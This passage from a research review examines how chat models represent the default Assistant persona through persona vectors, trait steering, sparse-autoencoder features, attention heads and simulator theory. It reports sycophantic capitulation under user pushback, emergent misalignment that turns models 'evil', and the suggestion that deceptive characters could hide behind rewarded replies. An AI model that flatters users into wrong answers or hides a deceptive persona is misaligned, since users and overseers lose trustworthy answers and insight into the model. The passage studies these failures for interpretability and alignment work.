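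Some of their vectors overlap. *Nervous* and *careless*, for example, point partly in the same direction, perhaps because texts about anxious people often describe them as distracted. Feng and colleagues maintain that the side effects of this overlap are predictable enough for the arithmetic to work.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, are more doubtful. They examined Big Five directions in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-8B and tried several ways of reducing the overlap between them, from mild adjustments to making them strictly orthogonal. They called the traits "slightly coupled" in an early version of the paper, but reported "substantial geometric dependence" in the published abstract. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, summarise the result as showing that making directions geometrically independent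 does not guarantee independent effects on behaviour.

Removing the overlap between trait vectors can weaken steering. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that the vectors for agreeableness and openness depended on each other, and that steering became much less effective once the researchers made them orthogonal. The shared part evidently contributed to the steering effect. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a more successful approach, which finds the vectors one at a time and adjusts each for the shift caused by the earlier ones. The resulting vectors are nearly orthogonal, and researchers can use them to control all five traits at once. This shows that researchers can construct independent controls for a model, but not that the model itself keeps its traits separate.

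The angle between two trait directions also depends on how researchers find them. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, then recorded its activations while it answered other questions in character. For each trait, they used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the characters' scores. The five directions were nearly orthogonal, and they correctly separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait.

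But regression can return orthogonal directions for traits whose effects on the activations overlap. Suppose that extraversion moves the activations along (1,0,1) and agreeableness moves them along (0,1,1), so both traits change the third coordinate. The cosine between these vectors is 0.5. Suppose also that the two traits vary independently across characters, each with variance 1, and that every coordinate has independent noise with variance 1.73. The best linear predictors are then proportional to (3.73, −1, 2.73) and (−1, 3.73, 2.73), whose dot product is zero. Each predictor partly subtracts the other trait's direction to predict its own trait more accurately. The predictors' orthogonality therefore reflects how best to predict the traits from the activations, while the traits still move the activations along overlapping directions.

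Frising and Balcells also found that their directions steered poorly. When the model had to choose five statements about itself from a list of ten, steering did shift its choices between introverted and extraverted statements. But steering had no effect at any strength once the prompt described an extraverted character, and it barely changed answers to open-ended questions even without that description. These weak results may be due more to the steering method than to the traits. Sadeghi and Becker had already found that the best directions for reading a trait are not the best for steering it. *The Steerable Self* compared methods on small Llama models and found that adding a trait vector to the activations worked most consistently, while steering with directions from probes (classifiers trained to read a trait) was unreliable. Frising and Balcells also steered only at the last token of the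 prompt, whereas Zeng and colleagues steered throughout the reply.

Rather than adding two trait vectors, Zai and colleagues extracted a single direction for two traits at once by contrasting characters who scored high on both with characters who scored low on both. They then checked how much of this joint direction they could rebuild from the two separate trait vectors. If the joint direction has length 1, the part they could not rebuild had an average length of 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B. When they used the vectors of two unrelated traits, the leftover lengths were 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, respectively. When they replaced the joint direction with a random one, the leftover length was 1.

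The leftover has a length of 0.38, which is only about 14% of the squared length, though Zai and colleagues call it substantial. Some of it may be sampling noise, because each direction is based on just ten characters at either end. The traits were eight "cognitive functions" from Carl Jung's theory of personality, which Zai and colleagues use only as convenient labels because the theory has a poor standing in psychology. The unrelated pairs also rebuilt part of the joint direction, so all these vectors must share a component. It is unclear what that component is, but it could be distance from the Assistant, which would fit the single-direction view rather well.

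A few trait vectors seem to combine into a fair approximation of a character, but the approximation gets worse when researchers steer strongly or combine traits that a model rarely shows together.

### Giving way under pushback

One form of sycophancy is easy to score, so it allows a stricter test of a single trait. A model answers a factual question correctly, the user objects, and the model either keeps its answer or switches to a wrong one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B with four kinds of objection, ranging from simple doubt to an emotional appeal. The models switched in 42% and 43% of cases.

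The researchers then looked for a direction, in the activations just before the second answer, that separates switching from holding firm. They compared only replies to the same question so that the direction would not pick up the topic. They scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen switch projects higher on it than a randomly chosen hold, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a pilot with 13 questions, the direction scored 0.81 on the data used to find it but 0.53 on questions left out. With the full data, the best scores on left-out questions were 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, far below the 0.70 minimum the researchers had set beforehand for a usable direction. The same procedure perfectly identified whether the prompt contained an objection, so it can find a direction when a strong one exists.

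Two months later the same researchers published *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which covers eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.78, Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.72 and Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.71, but no model with fewer than 7 billion parameters reached 0.70.

They then ablated the direction at every layer. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 13.0% of its correct answers for wrong ones, down from 17.8% without ablation, a drop of 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). Ablation made no detectable difference in Llama-3.1-8B, and they did not test it on the 14B model. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that a direction affects behaviour only if it is well above the bar, and point out that ablating the weak direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no detectable effect either. But the interval for that model runs from a drop of 5.9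 points to a rise of 2.1, so the effect could have been as large as in the 7B model.

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the estimated direction removed a quarter of the giving way, which shows that the direction plays a causal part in it. The other three quarters may depend on other directions or circuits, but a badly estimated direction would produce the same result. Suppose the behaviour did depend on a single direction $u$, and the estimate $w$ had a cosine of $\cos\theta$ with it. Ablating $w$ would remove only a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of the component along $u$, which is a quarter when the cosine is 0.5. An estimate this poor is quite possible, since it came from only 75 questions. If a direction fitted to many more questions still removed only a quarter of the behaviour, the case for other causes would be much stronger.

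The Llama result can be reconciled with that of Chen and colleagues, who made the same model sycophantic by adding a vector. Adding a vector tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the model needs it. The two vectors also come from different contrasts. Chen and colleagues compared replies from a model told to be sycophantic with replies from one told not to be, whereas Aamir and Bin Adil compared a model that gave in without being told to with the same model holding firm. "Sycophancy" may also cover more than one trait, since Aamir and Bin Adil cite work that found separate directions for sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. A list of trait directions depends on which traits researchers choose, and everyday words for character may not match the divisions inside a model.

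### From vectors to regions

Beckmann and Butlin organise the research on persona vectors around three hypotheses. The first, which they consider well supported, is that the vectors are gateway features, which switch on behaviour that the network could already produce. As evidence, they cite the layer experiments and emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Examples of insecure code can hardly teach a model to admire dictators, so the training must have switched on behaviour the model was already capable of.

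The second is that the vectors together form a persona space, in which a combination of values specifies the model's general character. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence promising but limited, since it comes mainly from the role map of Lu and colleagues. Beckmann and Butlin's own account raises a further difficulty, because they reserve the word "persona" for a stable character with consistent values and regard most prompted roles as shallower than that. For instance, an Assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model in which researchers have induced the character more deeply does not. Lu and colleagues built their map entirely from prompted roles, so it may describe these shallow performances better than it describes personas.

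The third hypothesis is that persona space contains distinct regions, or basins. A model tends to settle into one and is hard to move out of it. Small fluctuations within a region would be like moods, and a move to another region would be a change of character. If this is right, "the Assistant" refers to a range of values along several directions, with a natural boundary.

Beckmann and Butlin claim only partial evidence for this, and discuss three candidates. They are most confident about the Assistant, because post-training is meant to produce it and models seem to move away from it only under pressure from the conversation. The second is an "evil" region. Fine-tuning models on unrelated kinds of bad advice shifts them in similar directions, and models that turn evil during a conversation are hard to bring back. The third is "Aura", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for a character that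 many users report meeting and that says it is conscious. Lu and colleagues found that a model's projection on the Assistant Axis fell steadily as a conversation drew it towards such a character.

A steady fall fits a smooth slope better than a move between two basins, which should show a jump somewhere. The difficulty of leaving a region may also have another explanation. A model rereads the whole conversation as it writes, including its own earlier replies, so it may stay in character because those replies are in that character. One of Beckmann and Butlin's own experiments gives some evidence for this. In a conversation where Qwen 3 32B had become Aura-like, they shifted only the stored activations for its past replies, by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. They then asked it ten times who it was. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one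 called itself a language model every time.

This small experiment on one conversation suggests that, whatever the shape of persona space, the character persists at least partly because of information the model retains from earlier in the conversation. To test for basins directly, researchers could start fresh conversations with the model steered to many different points between the Assistant and evil regions, then stop steering and record where the activations go. If the basins exist, most runs should end in one of the two regions. Beckmann and Butlin cite no experiment of this kind.

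## The case for a structure spread over many features

The Assistant Axis and the persona vectors capture only contrasts that researchers chose in advance. Danilov and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model when it speaks as the Assistant, when it plays a role and when it writes a story. They found a small core of features that bring out different parts of the Assistant, and much of this core stayed active when the model played a role.

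### From thousands of features to a few hundred

The researchers studied Gemma-3-4B, a Google chat model with 4 billion parameters and 34 layers. They took 100 everyday messages and rewrote each to express each of 25 emotions towards the model, the user or a third person, which gave 7,500 messages. They chose emotional messages because these should make differences between speakers easier to see. The model answered them as the Assistant, then again in each of four roles: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and a dog named Poppy. It also wrote 5,000 stories in which a character expresses one of the emotions, bringing the total to 42,500 samples.

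They looked for features at the five tokens between the user's turn and the model's, at the word "you" in the message and at the word "I" in the reply, because information about the speaker is likely to collect in these places. They found 11,755 active features at layer 9, 31,357 at layer 17 and 26,364 at layer 22.

The researchers removed most of these features with three filters. They dropped features that were active in too few samples (fewer than 40% for the tokens between turns and fewer than 60% for the pronouns) and features that were about equally common in all the settings. They also dropped features between turns that disappeared when the instruction changed from, say, "You are" to "Respond as".

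They then steered with each remaining feature, using four prompts about the Assistant's identity, four that assigned a role and four that asked for a story. They added and subtracted the feature at twice its peak strength and collected three replies for each prompt and direction, or 72 per feature. A judge model, Qwen-3.7 Max, compared these with unsteered replies and described the most consistent change. A feature passed if that change appeared in at least 10 of the 12 replies for at least two of the six combinations of prompt type and steering direction. This left 108, 225 and 196 features, which the researchers sorted by effect.

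| Effect of steering | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the text more vivid and literary (narrative) | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Changes the tone, e.g. to childlike or formal | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Brings in a subject, e.g. dogs or teaching | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Induces the Assistant | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| All retained features, including other effects | 108 | 225 | 196 |

The judge's labels seem accurate. On 191 replies that a human annotator also labelled, 90% of the effects the judge reported matched the annotator's labels, and the judge found 98% of the effects the annotator had marked. But the steering test is lenient. When the researchers steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of them passed. A strong enough push in almost any direction changes the text somehow, so passing the test is weak evidence about a feature.

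The kind of effect is more informative, because none of the 86 random directions that passed induced the Assistant. This is moderately good evidence at layer 9, where the chance of seeing no cases would have been about 6% if random directions induced the Assistant as often as the retained features did. The evidence is much weaker at layers 17 and 22, where that chance would have been 51% and 82%. Random dictionary features would have been a harder control, because they point in directions along which the model's activations vary.

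### Three jobs among the Assistant features

Four features at layer 9 make the model speak as the Assistant. When the model is playing an elven archivist named Lyra, steering with one of them makes it stop speaking as her and discuss what sort of character she is. To check whether these features simply interfere with the instruction to play a role, Danilov and colleagues started steering after the role had begun. Three of the four still made the model return to the Assistant, but only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message.

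These features are mostly active outside ordinary Assistant replies. One is active at the start of every story and nowhere else. *The Assistant in Disguise*, a forum post presenting the study, suggests that the features handle the model's current task, and that the Assistant returns because changing tasks interrupts the construction of the role. If so, the features help determine which character speaks, but they don't help make the Assistant's replies sound like the Assistant.

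Six features, four of them at layer 17, each give a character one of the Assistant's habits without changing the character's identity. One makes the character comfort the user and validate their feelings, and others make it ask whether there are any questions or promise that it is there to help. When steered with one of them, the character Lyra remains an archivist but keeps asking whether the visitor has questions.

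The remaining five features affect identity. At layer 9, one turns the role the model is playing into an overeager assistant, and two make the model describe itself as an AI. One at layer 17 also makes its self-descriptions sound like an AI's, but more vaguely. The last, at layer 22, represents only the idea of being Gemma, a language model from Google.

The Assistant's features become narrower in later layers, going from the choice of speaker and a broad identity to habits, and then to a few specific facts. Some of this narrowing may come from the method, since steering at layer 22 leaves only a dozen layers for a broad change to develop. The features at the three layers can't be counted as fifteen separate parts, because the residual stream carries information to later layers, and the AI identity at layer 22 may partly be the one from layer 9.

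The counts also depend on the thresholds. The researchers set the 40% floor by assuming that a dictionary splits each underlying feature into about 2.5 entries, a figure taken from measurements of other dictionaries. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) finds this kind of redundancy concentrated among a dictionary's dominant features, which is a concern for any study that keeps only frequently active features.

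But pieces of a single feature should have similar effects when researchers steer with them, and most of the Assistant features don't. For example, one makes a dog comfort the user, while another makes it say that it is a language model. Splitting is a more plausible explanation for the four summoning features, whose effects are more alike.

### What a role keeps

On average, the six habit features were active in 81.8% of Assistant samples and 56.6% of role-play samples. The table gives some of the percentages behind these averages, along with those for two identity features.

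| Feature (layer) | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts and validates the user (17) | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Asks whether there are questions (17) | 85.1 | 89.9 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Reassures that it is here to help (17) | 85.4 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 69.3 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| Mentions having a task (22) | 71.2 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 90.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
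| Is an AI or language model (9) | 94.9 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 98.9 | 47.0 | 21.1 |
| Is Gemma, made by Google (22) | 86.2 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 67.7 | 28.4 | 0.0 |

The overall average hides large differences between roles. Averaging the six habit features separately for each role gives about 74% for the robot, 63% for Jane, 59% for Jamy and 29% for Poppy. More importantly, the roles keep different parts. Jane asks for questions more reliably than the Assistant does but seldom mentions a task, while the robot does the reverse. In tone and subject matter, Jane is the closest of the four to the Assistant at layer 22 and the robot is the furthest away. Earlier, a made-up consultant and robot had the same projection despite lacking different parts of the Assistant, and these two roles are a real example of parts varying separately. (They need not have equal projections on the Assistant Axis, which nobody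 has checked.)

The Assistant and all four roles also share fewer features in later layers, with 24 in common at layer 9 but only 9 at layer 22. This fits the researchers' view that a role is the Assistant with something added, because the additions, such as dogs and childishness for Poppy, mostly appear in the later layers.

However, a feature can be active in a role without being as strong as it is in the Assistant. The comforting feature is active in nearly every Poppy reply, but its average strength is less than half of what it is for the Assistant. The messages were also all emotional, which would be expected to activate this feature. It is unclear whether it would still be active in a reply on an unemotional topic, such as a pirate explaining tide tables.

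Story characters almost entirely lack the core. With one exception, the habit and identity features were active in at most 2.2% of stories, and steering with most of them had no effect on story characters. However, the filters exaggerate this contrast, because they removed any feature whose rates across the Assistant, the four roles and the stories had a normalised entropy above 0.95, where 1 means equally common in all six. A feature present in every Assistant and role-play sample would have been removed if it also appeared in more than about 17% of stories. The exception in the table, the AI identity at layer 9, only just passed, with an entropy of about 0.949. So the study shows that some parts of the Assistant are missing from stories, but its filters would have removed almost any part that stories share in full.

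The stories also came from a different kind of request, with no upset user to comfort, while the Assistant and the roles answered nearly the same messages. Asking for a story in which a character replies to those messages would show whether the missing features depend on the speaker or on the situation.

### Immersive Simulation Mode

None of the retained features gives a character the Assistant's manner of speaking and nothing else. Danilov and colleagues argue that this manner is what remains when another set of features is inactive. When those features are active, the model is in what they call Immersive Simulation Mode. They identify two components of this mode in Gemma, both at layer 9.

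One feature acts like a launch switch, active on only 1–3% of tokens, typically on the line break just before the reply. It appeared in over 90% of samples for every role and in every requested story, but in only 7.7% of Assistant samples. It appeared in only 20.5% of samples where the model continued a story without being asked to tell one, which suggests that the feature responds to the request.

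The other feature stays active through long stretches of a character's speech. It appeared in all stories, including continuations, and in at least 97.5% of samples for Jamy, the robot and Poppy, but in 4.3% for the Assistant. Jane, whose manner is the most Assistant-like, was at 45%. Subtracting this feature makes the characters less theatrical. Lyra normally opens by mentioning silver spectacles and a moss-green velvet robe, but without the feature she begins, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here."

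The speech feature is sometimes active in ordinary Assistant replies. Its highest rates across all combinations of emotion and target were 23% for stress and 16.2% for anger. Playful messages triggered it about 6% of the time, regardless of target. One user addressed the model as a "wise digital oracle" and asked it to settle an argument about a shared drive. The model replied with a stage direction about adjusting its digital spectacles. Subtracting the feature restored a plain offer to help.

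*The Assistant in Disguise* speculates that this happens because developers train the Assistant on a limited range of situations, and the immersive mode gives the model more flexibility when a user's emotions fall outside that range. Nobody has tested this. A more mundane explanation is that the feature tracks vivid, expressive writing, a style the Assistant picks up from the user. Testing neutral requests written in colourful prose would help distinguish the two explanations.

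The dictionary may also be the reason Danilov and colleagues found no feature for the Assistant's manner. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, argue that dictionaries trained on single tokens tend to miss properties of a whole reply, including style and persona. They trained one on Qwen 2.5 7B's activations, averaged over each turn. In one of their hand-picked examples, a reply wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged dictionary had active features for wrong answers, while the single-token one had only features for numbers and digits. A plain, professional manner also runs through a whole reply, so a turn-averaged dictionary might well contain a feature for it.

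### Many features, one axis

Eleven narrative features (six at layer 9, three at layer 17 and two at layer 22) are opposed to the Assistant. Subtracting any of them made the model comment on its task as the Assistant or gave characters the Assistant's manner. Conversely, subtracting four of the Assistant features made the text more literary. No other type of feature showed this opposition.

Danilov and colleagues built their own version of the Assistant Axis from role-play and Assistant replies to 40 neutral prompts. They then steered with each feature and measured how far the activations moved along this axis at every later layer.

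Adding a feature that overlaps with the axis would move the activations along it even if the later layers did nothing. The researchers estimated this effect from 40 random dictionary features and removed it from the results. Adding and subtracting each of the 11 narrative features gave positions 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations further apart than its overlap alone would predict, at the layer where that feature had its largest effect. At nearly all the layers measured, adding the features moved the model towards the roles, and subtracting them moved it towards the Assistant.

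One direction and many features can therefore describe the same model. With feature directions $D_i$, strengths $z_i$ and offset $c$, the projection of an activation $h$ on an axis $w$ is

$$w \cdot h \approx z_1\,(w \cdot D_1) + z_2\,(w \cdot D_2) + \dots + w \cdot c$$

The single number is a weighted total of the feature strengths, so anything that changes the total moves the model along the axis.

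The total along the Assistant axis can be misleading. The identity feature at layer 17 makes characters describe themselves in AI-like terms, yet adding it moved the model away from the Assistant, by 2.6 standard deviations at one layer. Danilov and colleagues attribute this to the feature's cosine similarity of 0.48 with one of the narrative features. Someone who measured only the axis would have concluded that the model was losing its Assistant identity, even though it was talking more like an AI.

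The axis also appears when researchers start from features. *Persona Explorer*, a five-week student project by Demir, described many roles in Gemma 3 27B by their feature strengths and ran a principal component analysis. The first component again had assistant-like roles at one end and theatrical ones at the other.

### Why removing one feature does little

In a preliminary check by Danilov and colleagues, removing a feature rarely took anything away from the Assistant, although it should if the feature is part of it. One reason they give is that the dictionary may have split the underlying feature, so the remaining pieces still work when one is removed. The other is that the model represents the same information at several tokens, so it can recover at one token what the researchers removed at another. They therefore relied on steering, because adding a signal works even when there are several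 copies of it.

Redundancy is a reasonable explanation, but a feature that plays no part in normal replies would give the same result. Such a feature might still affect the text under strong steering, especially at twice its peak strength. Removing larger and larger groups of Assistant features from all tokens would distinguish between these explanations. If the features carry the character redundantly, the Assistant's habits should persist through the first few removals and then break down. Until someone runs this test, there is good evidence that these features *can* produce parts of the Assistant, but weaker evidence that the model depends on them.

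### The same pattern in Llama

Because a 4-billion-parameter model is small and the results could have come from its particular dictionaries, Danilov and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B, using dictionaries twice as large that another group had trained. At layers 7, 15 and 23, 274, 314 and 417 features passed the filters, respectively.

The study found six habit features and three identity features, which together were active in 74.2% of Assistant samples, 56.4% of role-play samples and at most 0.1% of stories. At the three layers, the Assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 features with the roles, and 0, 2 and 4 with the stories. The number of features common to the Assistant and all four roles fell with depth, from 45 to 10.

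One Llama feature at layer 15 served the same function as both immersive features in Gemma. It was never active in single Assistant replies and almost always active in roles and stories. In longer emotional conversations, its activation rose to the level seen in roles by the fourth turn, whereas Gemma's speech feature was high from the first turn. The same kind of feature can therefore be involved in both sudden and gradual persona drift.

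The replication makes it unlikely that the core is a quirk of one model or dictionary. But it reused the same messages, roles and filters, so it can't resolve the doubts about stories or emotional prompts. Four roles are also very few compared with the 275 that Lu and colleagues used, and neither model is close in size to the systems most people use.

### Other dictionaries

Another way to look for the Assistant is to find what post-training added. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a single dictionary on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each feature has a separate direction for each version, so if a feature matters only to the chat model, its direction for the base model has almost no length.

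The features specific to the chat model included several for refusing different kinds of requests, one for questions about the model's own experiences, and one for false statements by the user. About 40% of these features were active mainly on the tokens that mark where a turn begins or ends, which supports Danilov and colleagues' decision to look at those tokens.

To measure how much these features explain, Minder and colleagues added the chat model's features to activations from the older version. They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. On nine early tokens of each reply, the 1,588 most chat-specific features closed about half of the gap between the two versions, and the next 1,588 closed 6%. The whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap on those early tokens but only 59% over full replies. Over full replies, the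 part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured.

Fifteen hundred features account for half of the gap. This looks very distributed, although post-training also teaches things that have little to do with character, such as how to summarise a text. The unexplained half makes it hard to list the Assistant's parts, because many of them may not be in the dictionary.

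Murugan's *Persona Subgraphs* compared eight personas in Gemma-2-2B and found that they shared only 21.3% of their features on average. Each had between 620 and 1,369 features of its own, concentrated in layers 21 to 24. The low overlap does not rule out a shared core, because the figure covers all the features that matter for a persona's output, and those for subject and style would far outnumber those for a handful of Assistant habits. The concentration in late layers is consistent with how roles separate in the larger Gemma model. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) connects features to persona vectors by breaking the average difference between replies with and without a trait into features that promote or suppress the trait.

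### Attention heads and circuits

A circuit would show how the model gets from the prompt "You are a pirate" to talking like a pirate, but there is little evidence of this kind. No published study seems to have traced the circuit that makes a chat model speak as the Assistant by default. Existing work covers traits or assigned roles.

The most substantial study, *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), examines attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has dozens of heads, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. For six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, the researchers computed a persona vector from the combined output of a layer's heads and measured how much each head contributed to it.

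In both layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, three heads were among the top contributors for all six traits. Steering at these heads alone brought out the traits, usually with less damage to the text than steering the whole residual stream. The researchers also switched off heads in Qwen while using a system prompt to tell the model to show a trait. Trait scores fell sharply as they switched off the high-scoring heads in layer 20 and two other layers. Switching off random heads had no such effect, and the replies stayed coherent.

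This differs from removing one dictionary feature, because it shows that the model depends on these heads to express a trait on request. It also complicates the distributed view, since six very different traits pass through the same narrow route. But the heads can write a different vector for each trait, so the traits need not share a direction. The route may also be less narrow in other models, since Izawa and colleagues found heads of this kind in several layers of Gemma-3-12B and a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3.

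All these traits came from instructions, so the heads may only carry an instruction from the system prompt to the reply. The default Assistant needs no instruction, so it might not depend on the heads. A useful next experiment would be to remove the heads with no system prompt and check whether the Assistant keeps its usual manner.

Two other studies used activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two slightly different prompts, copy one component's activations from one run to the other, and check whether the answer changes. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave Llama 3.2 1B multiple-choice questions under system prompts that differed only in a word, such as "good student" and "bad student". The earliest layers built up information about the identity at that word, and attention in layers 9 to 11 then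 used it to influence the answer. However, negative labels lowered the average probability of the right answer by only about 0.3 percentage points compared with positive ones. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) patched activations between prompts that gave the model the role of a capable or an unreliable search assistant and asked whether a document was relevant. Researchers can use answers as short as a letter or a yes to find where a role enters the computation, but they can learn very little from them about a character's values or manner.

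Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examines a role played by a commercial model, Claude Haiku 3.5. The model gives the square root of 27 correctly by default, but when a system prompt made it a preschool student, it replied that it didn't know. Isaac Kauvar traced the difference with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature affects later features and the output. In the graph, features for preschool-age children led to features for role-playing as a child, which strengthened a path towards "I don't know". Steering with one of the child features was enough to make the model answer that it was five when asked its age.

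The role strengthened a competing answer without erasing the knowledge, and only for problems that seemed hard, since the model could still give the square root of 25 as a preschooler. That fits the idea that a role is added to the Assistant, whose abilities remain underneath. But the evidence is one graph of one prompt, which Anthropic asks readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Graphs built token by token also become unwieldy in long conversations. Der and colleagues have adapted them to whole turns, which could make it practical to trace how a character persists or changes over many replies.

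## The case that the character is one simulation among many

Researchers who study axes, trait vectors and features start with the Assistant and look for its parts. The simulator view treats the Assistant as one of the many characters whose words the network can predict. On this view, how the network represents the Assistant depends mostly on how it represents characters in general.

Janus set out this view in 2022, calling the network that generates text one token at a time a *simulator* and the characters in that text *simulacra*. Janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern how people move without having those people's goals. On this view, a network can write a convincing schemer without scheming itself, and traits such as honesty or ignorance belong to a character rather than to the network.

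*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies the idea to chatbots. It concentrates on base models, which have only been pre-trained. A developer gives the model a short description of an assistant and some sample dialogue, and the model continues the text as that assistant would. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out, so the model does not have one fixed character as an actor who has studied a part does.

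Their illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person asks the model to think of an object, puts yes-or-no questions to it, and finally gives up. The model then names an object that fits all its answers. If the person has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, so it can't have picked one at the start. (A model that reasons in hidden text could write an object down first, which avoids the problem.)

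In symbols, with $k$ standing for a possible character,

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{text})\; P(\text{next token} \mid k, \text{text})$$

The first factor is the weight on each character, which shifts as the conversation goes on. The second is how that character would continue the conversation. Shanahan and colleagues call this range of characters a superposition, which is different from the superposition of features. They take no position on whether the network represents the characters internally. The formula describes the network's output, and a network could produce that output without any separable part that stores the character weights. So simulator theory does not, by itself, predict an Assistant direction.

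The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *the void* (2025), applied the same distinction to the Assistant and argued that the character is under-specified, partly because it is defined in terms of itself. To predict the Assistant's next words, the network needs information about what the Assistant is like. If the only information is that the Assistant is a language model that predicts words, it doesn't help the network predict which words come next. A commenter on *the void* added that many different characters, some of them deceptive, would give the replies that training rewards. If so, researchers who average over default replies may be averaging over several characters that give the same answers to ordinary questions.

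### The persona selection model

Building on these ideas, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hypothesized in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training selects and refines a character the network can already simulate.

The characters a network can simulate come from pre-training and include real people, fictional characters and AI systems. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference while he secretly wants the same job, a network has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants.

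A base model already gives passable answers when the text looks like a dialogue between a user and an assistant. Fine-tuning makes that assistant more knowledgeable and helpful without "fundamentally changing its nature", according to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*. The resulting character need not match any one person in the training text. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a character assembled from fragments of many speakers may also inherit values its developers never intended.

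Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Training on a reply strengthens the characters who would have given it, including their other traits. This would explain a result they cite, in which models trained to use archaic bird names also began to give 38 as the number of U.S. states.

Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose the network gives a weight of 1% to the Assistant being a nineteenth-century writer, who would use the old name half the time, and 99% to a modern one, who would use it once in a thousand times. After one example, Bayes' rule gives the nineteenth-century writer a weight of

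$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.83$$

and that writer's beliefs about the number of states come along too.

Explanations like this are easy to fit afterwards. If one modern writer in fifty liked old bird names, the same example would raise the weight only to about 20%, and a model that stayed in the present day would also have seemed to confirm the theory. Insecure code raises the same problem, because careless programmers write it far more often than malicious ones do. Defenders can fairly reply that the theory needs only an *increase* in the weight on malicious characters compared with the original model, however rare they were to begin with. But that makes the prediction weaker, and making it precise would require estimating the rates in advance. Predictions about the inside of the network are harder to adjust after the fact.

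### What a direction would be

On this view, a direction such as the Assistant Axis probably works like one of Beckmann and Butlin's gateway features, in that it selects the character. The machinery that turns the selection into words serves every character and spans much of the network. For example, the model would use the same knowledge of compound interest to write a debt adviser and a loan shark in a novel.

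There is also a reason why a pointer might be a direction. When a network compares the Assistant, $A$, with another character, $B$, the evidence from successive tokens adds up on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log \frac{P(A \mid \text{text})}{P(B \mid \text{text})} = \log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_i \log \frac{P(\text{token}_i \mid A, \text{earlier tokens})}{P(\text{token}_i \mid B, \text{earlier tokens})}$$

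The residual stream works by addition, so it could conveniently hold this running total as a projection on one direction. Steering would add a constant to the total. If the odds were 99 to 1 in favour of the Assistant, subtracting 4.6 would make them even, and subtracting 9.2 would make them 99 to 1 against. Steadily increasing the steering would then change the speaker fairly abruptly, and a reply from near the midpoint would come from one character or the other instead of a blend. This would be a convenient design, but the argument doesn't show that any network uses it. It also covers only two characters. Choosing among hundreds would need more directions, though fewer than one per character if the characters share traits. That is compatible with the 4 to 19 components that Lu and colleagues found.

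The pointer picture predicts that directions for character traits exist before post-training, and that a direction found from story characters also works on the Assistant. It also predicts that removing the pointer changes which character is speaking, while damaging the shared machinery harms many characters at once. Evidence that the Assistant depends on large circuits that no other character uses would count against the picture. The core of features that Danilov and colleagues found in played roles but not in story characters already counts somewhat against it.

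### Features that survive post-training

Marks and colleagues collect evidence that post-training mostly reuses concepts the base model already has. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version. If post-training had rebuilt the network's concepts, these autoencoders should reconstruct the new activations badly.

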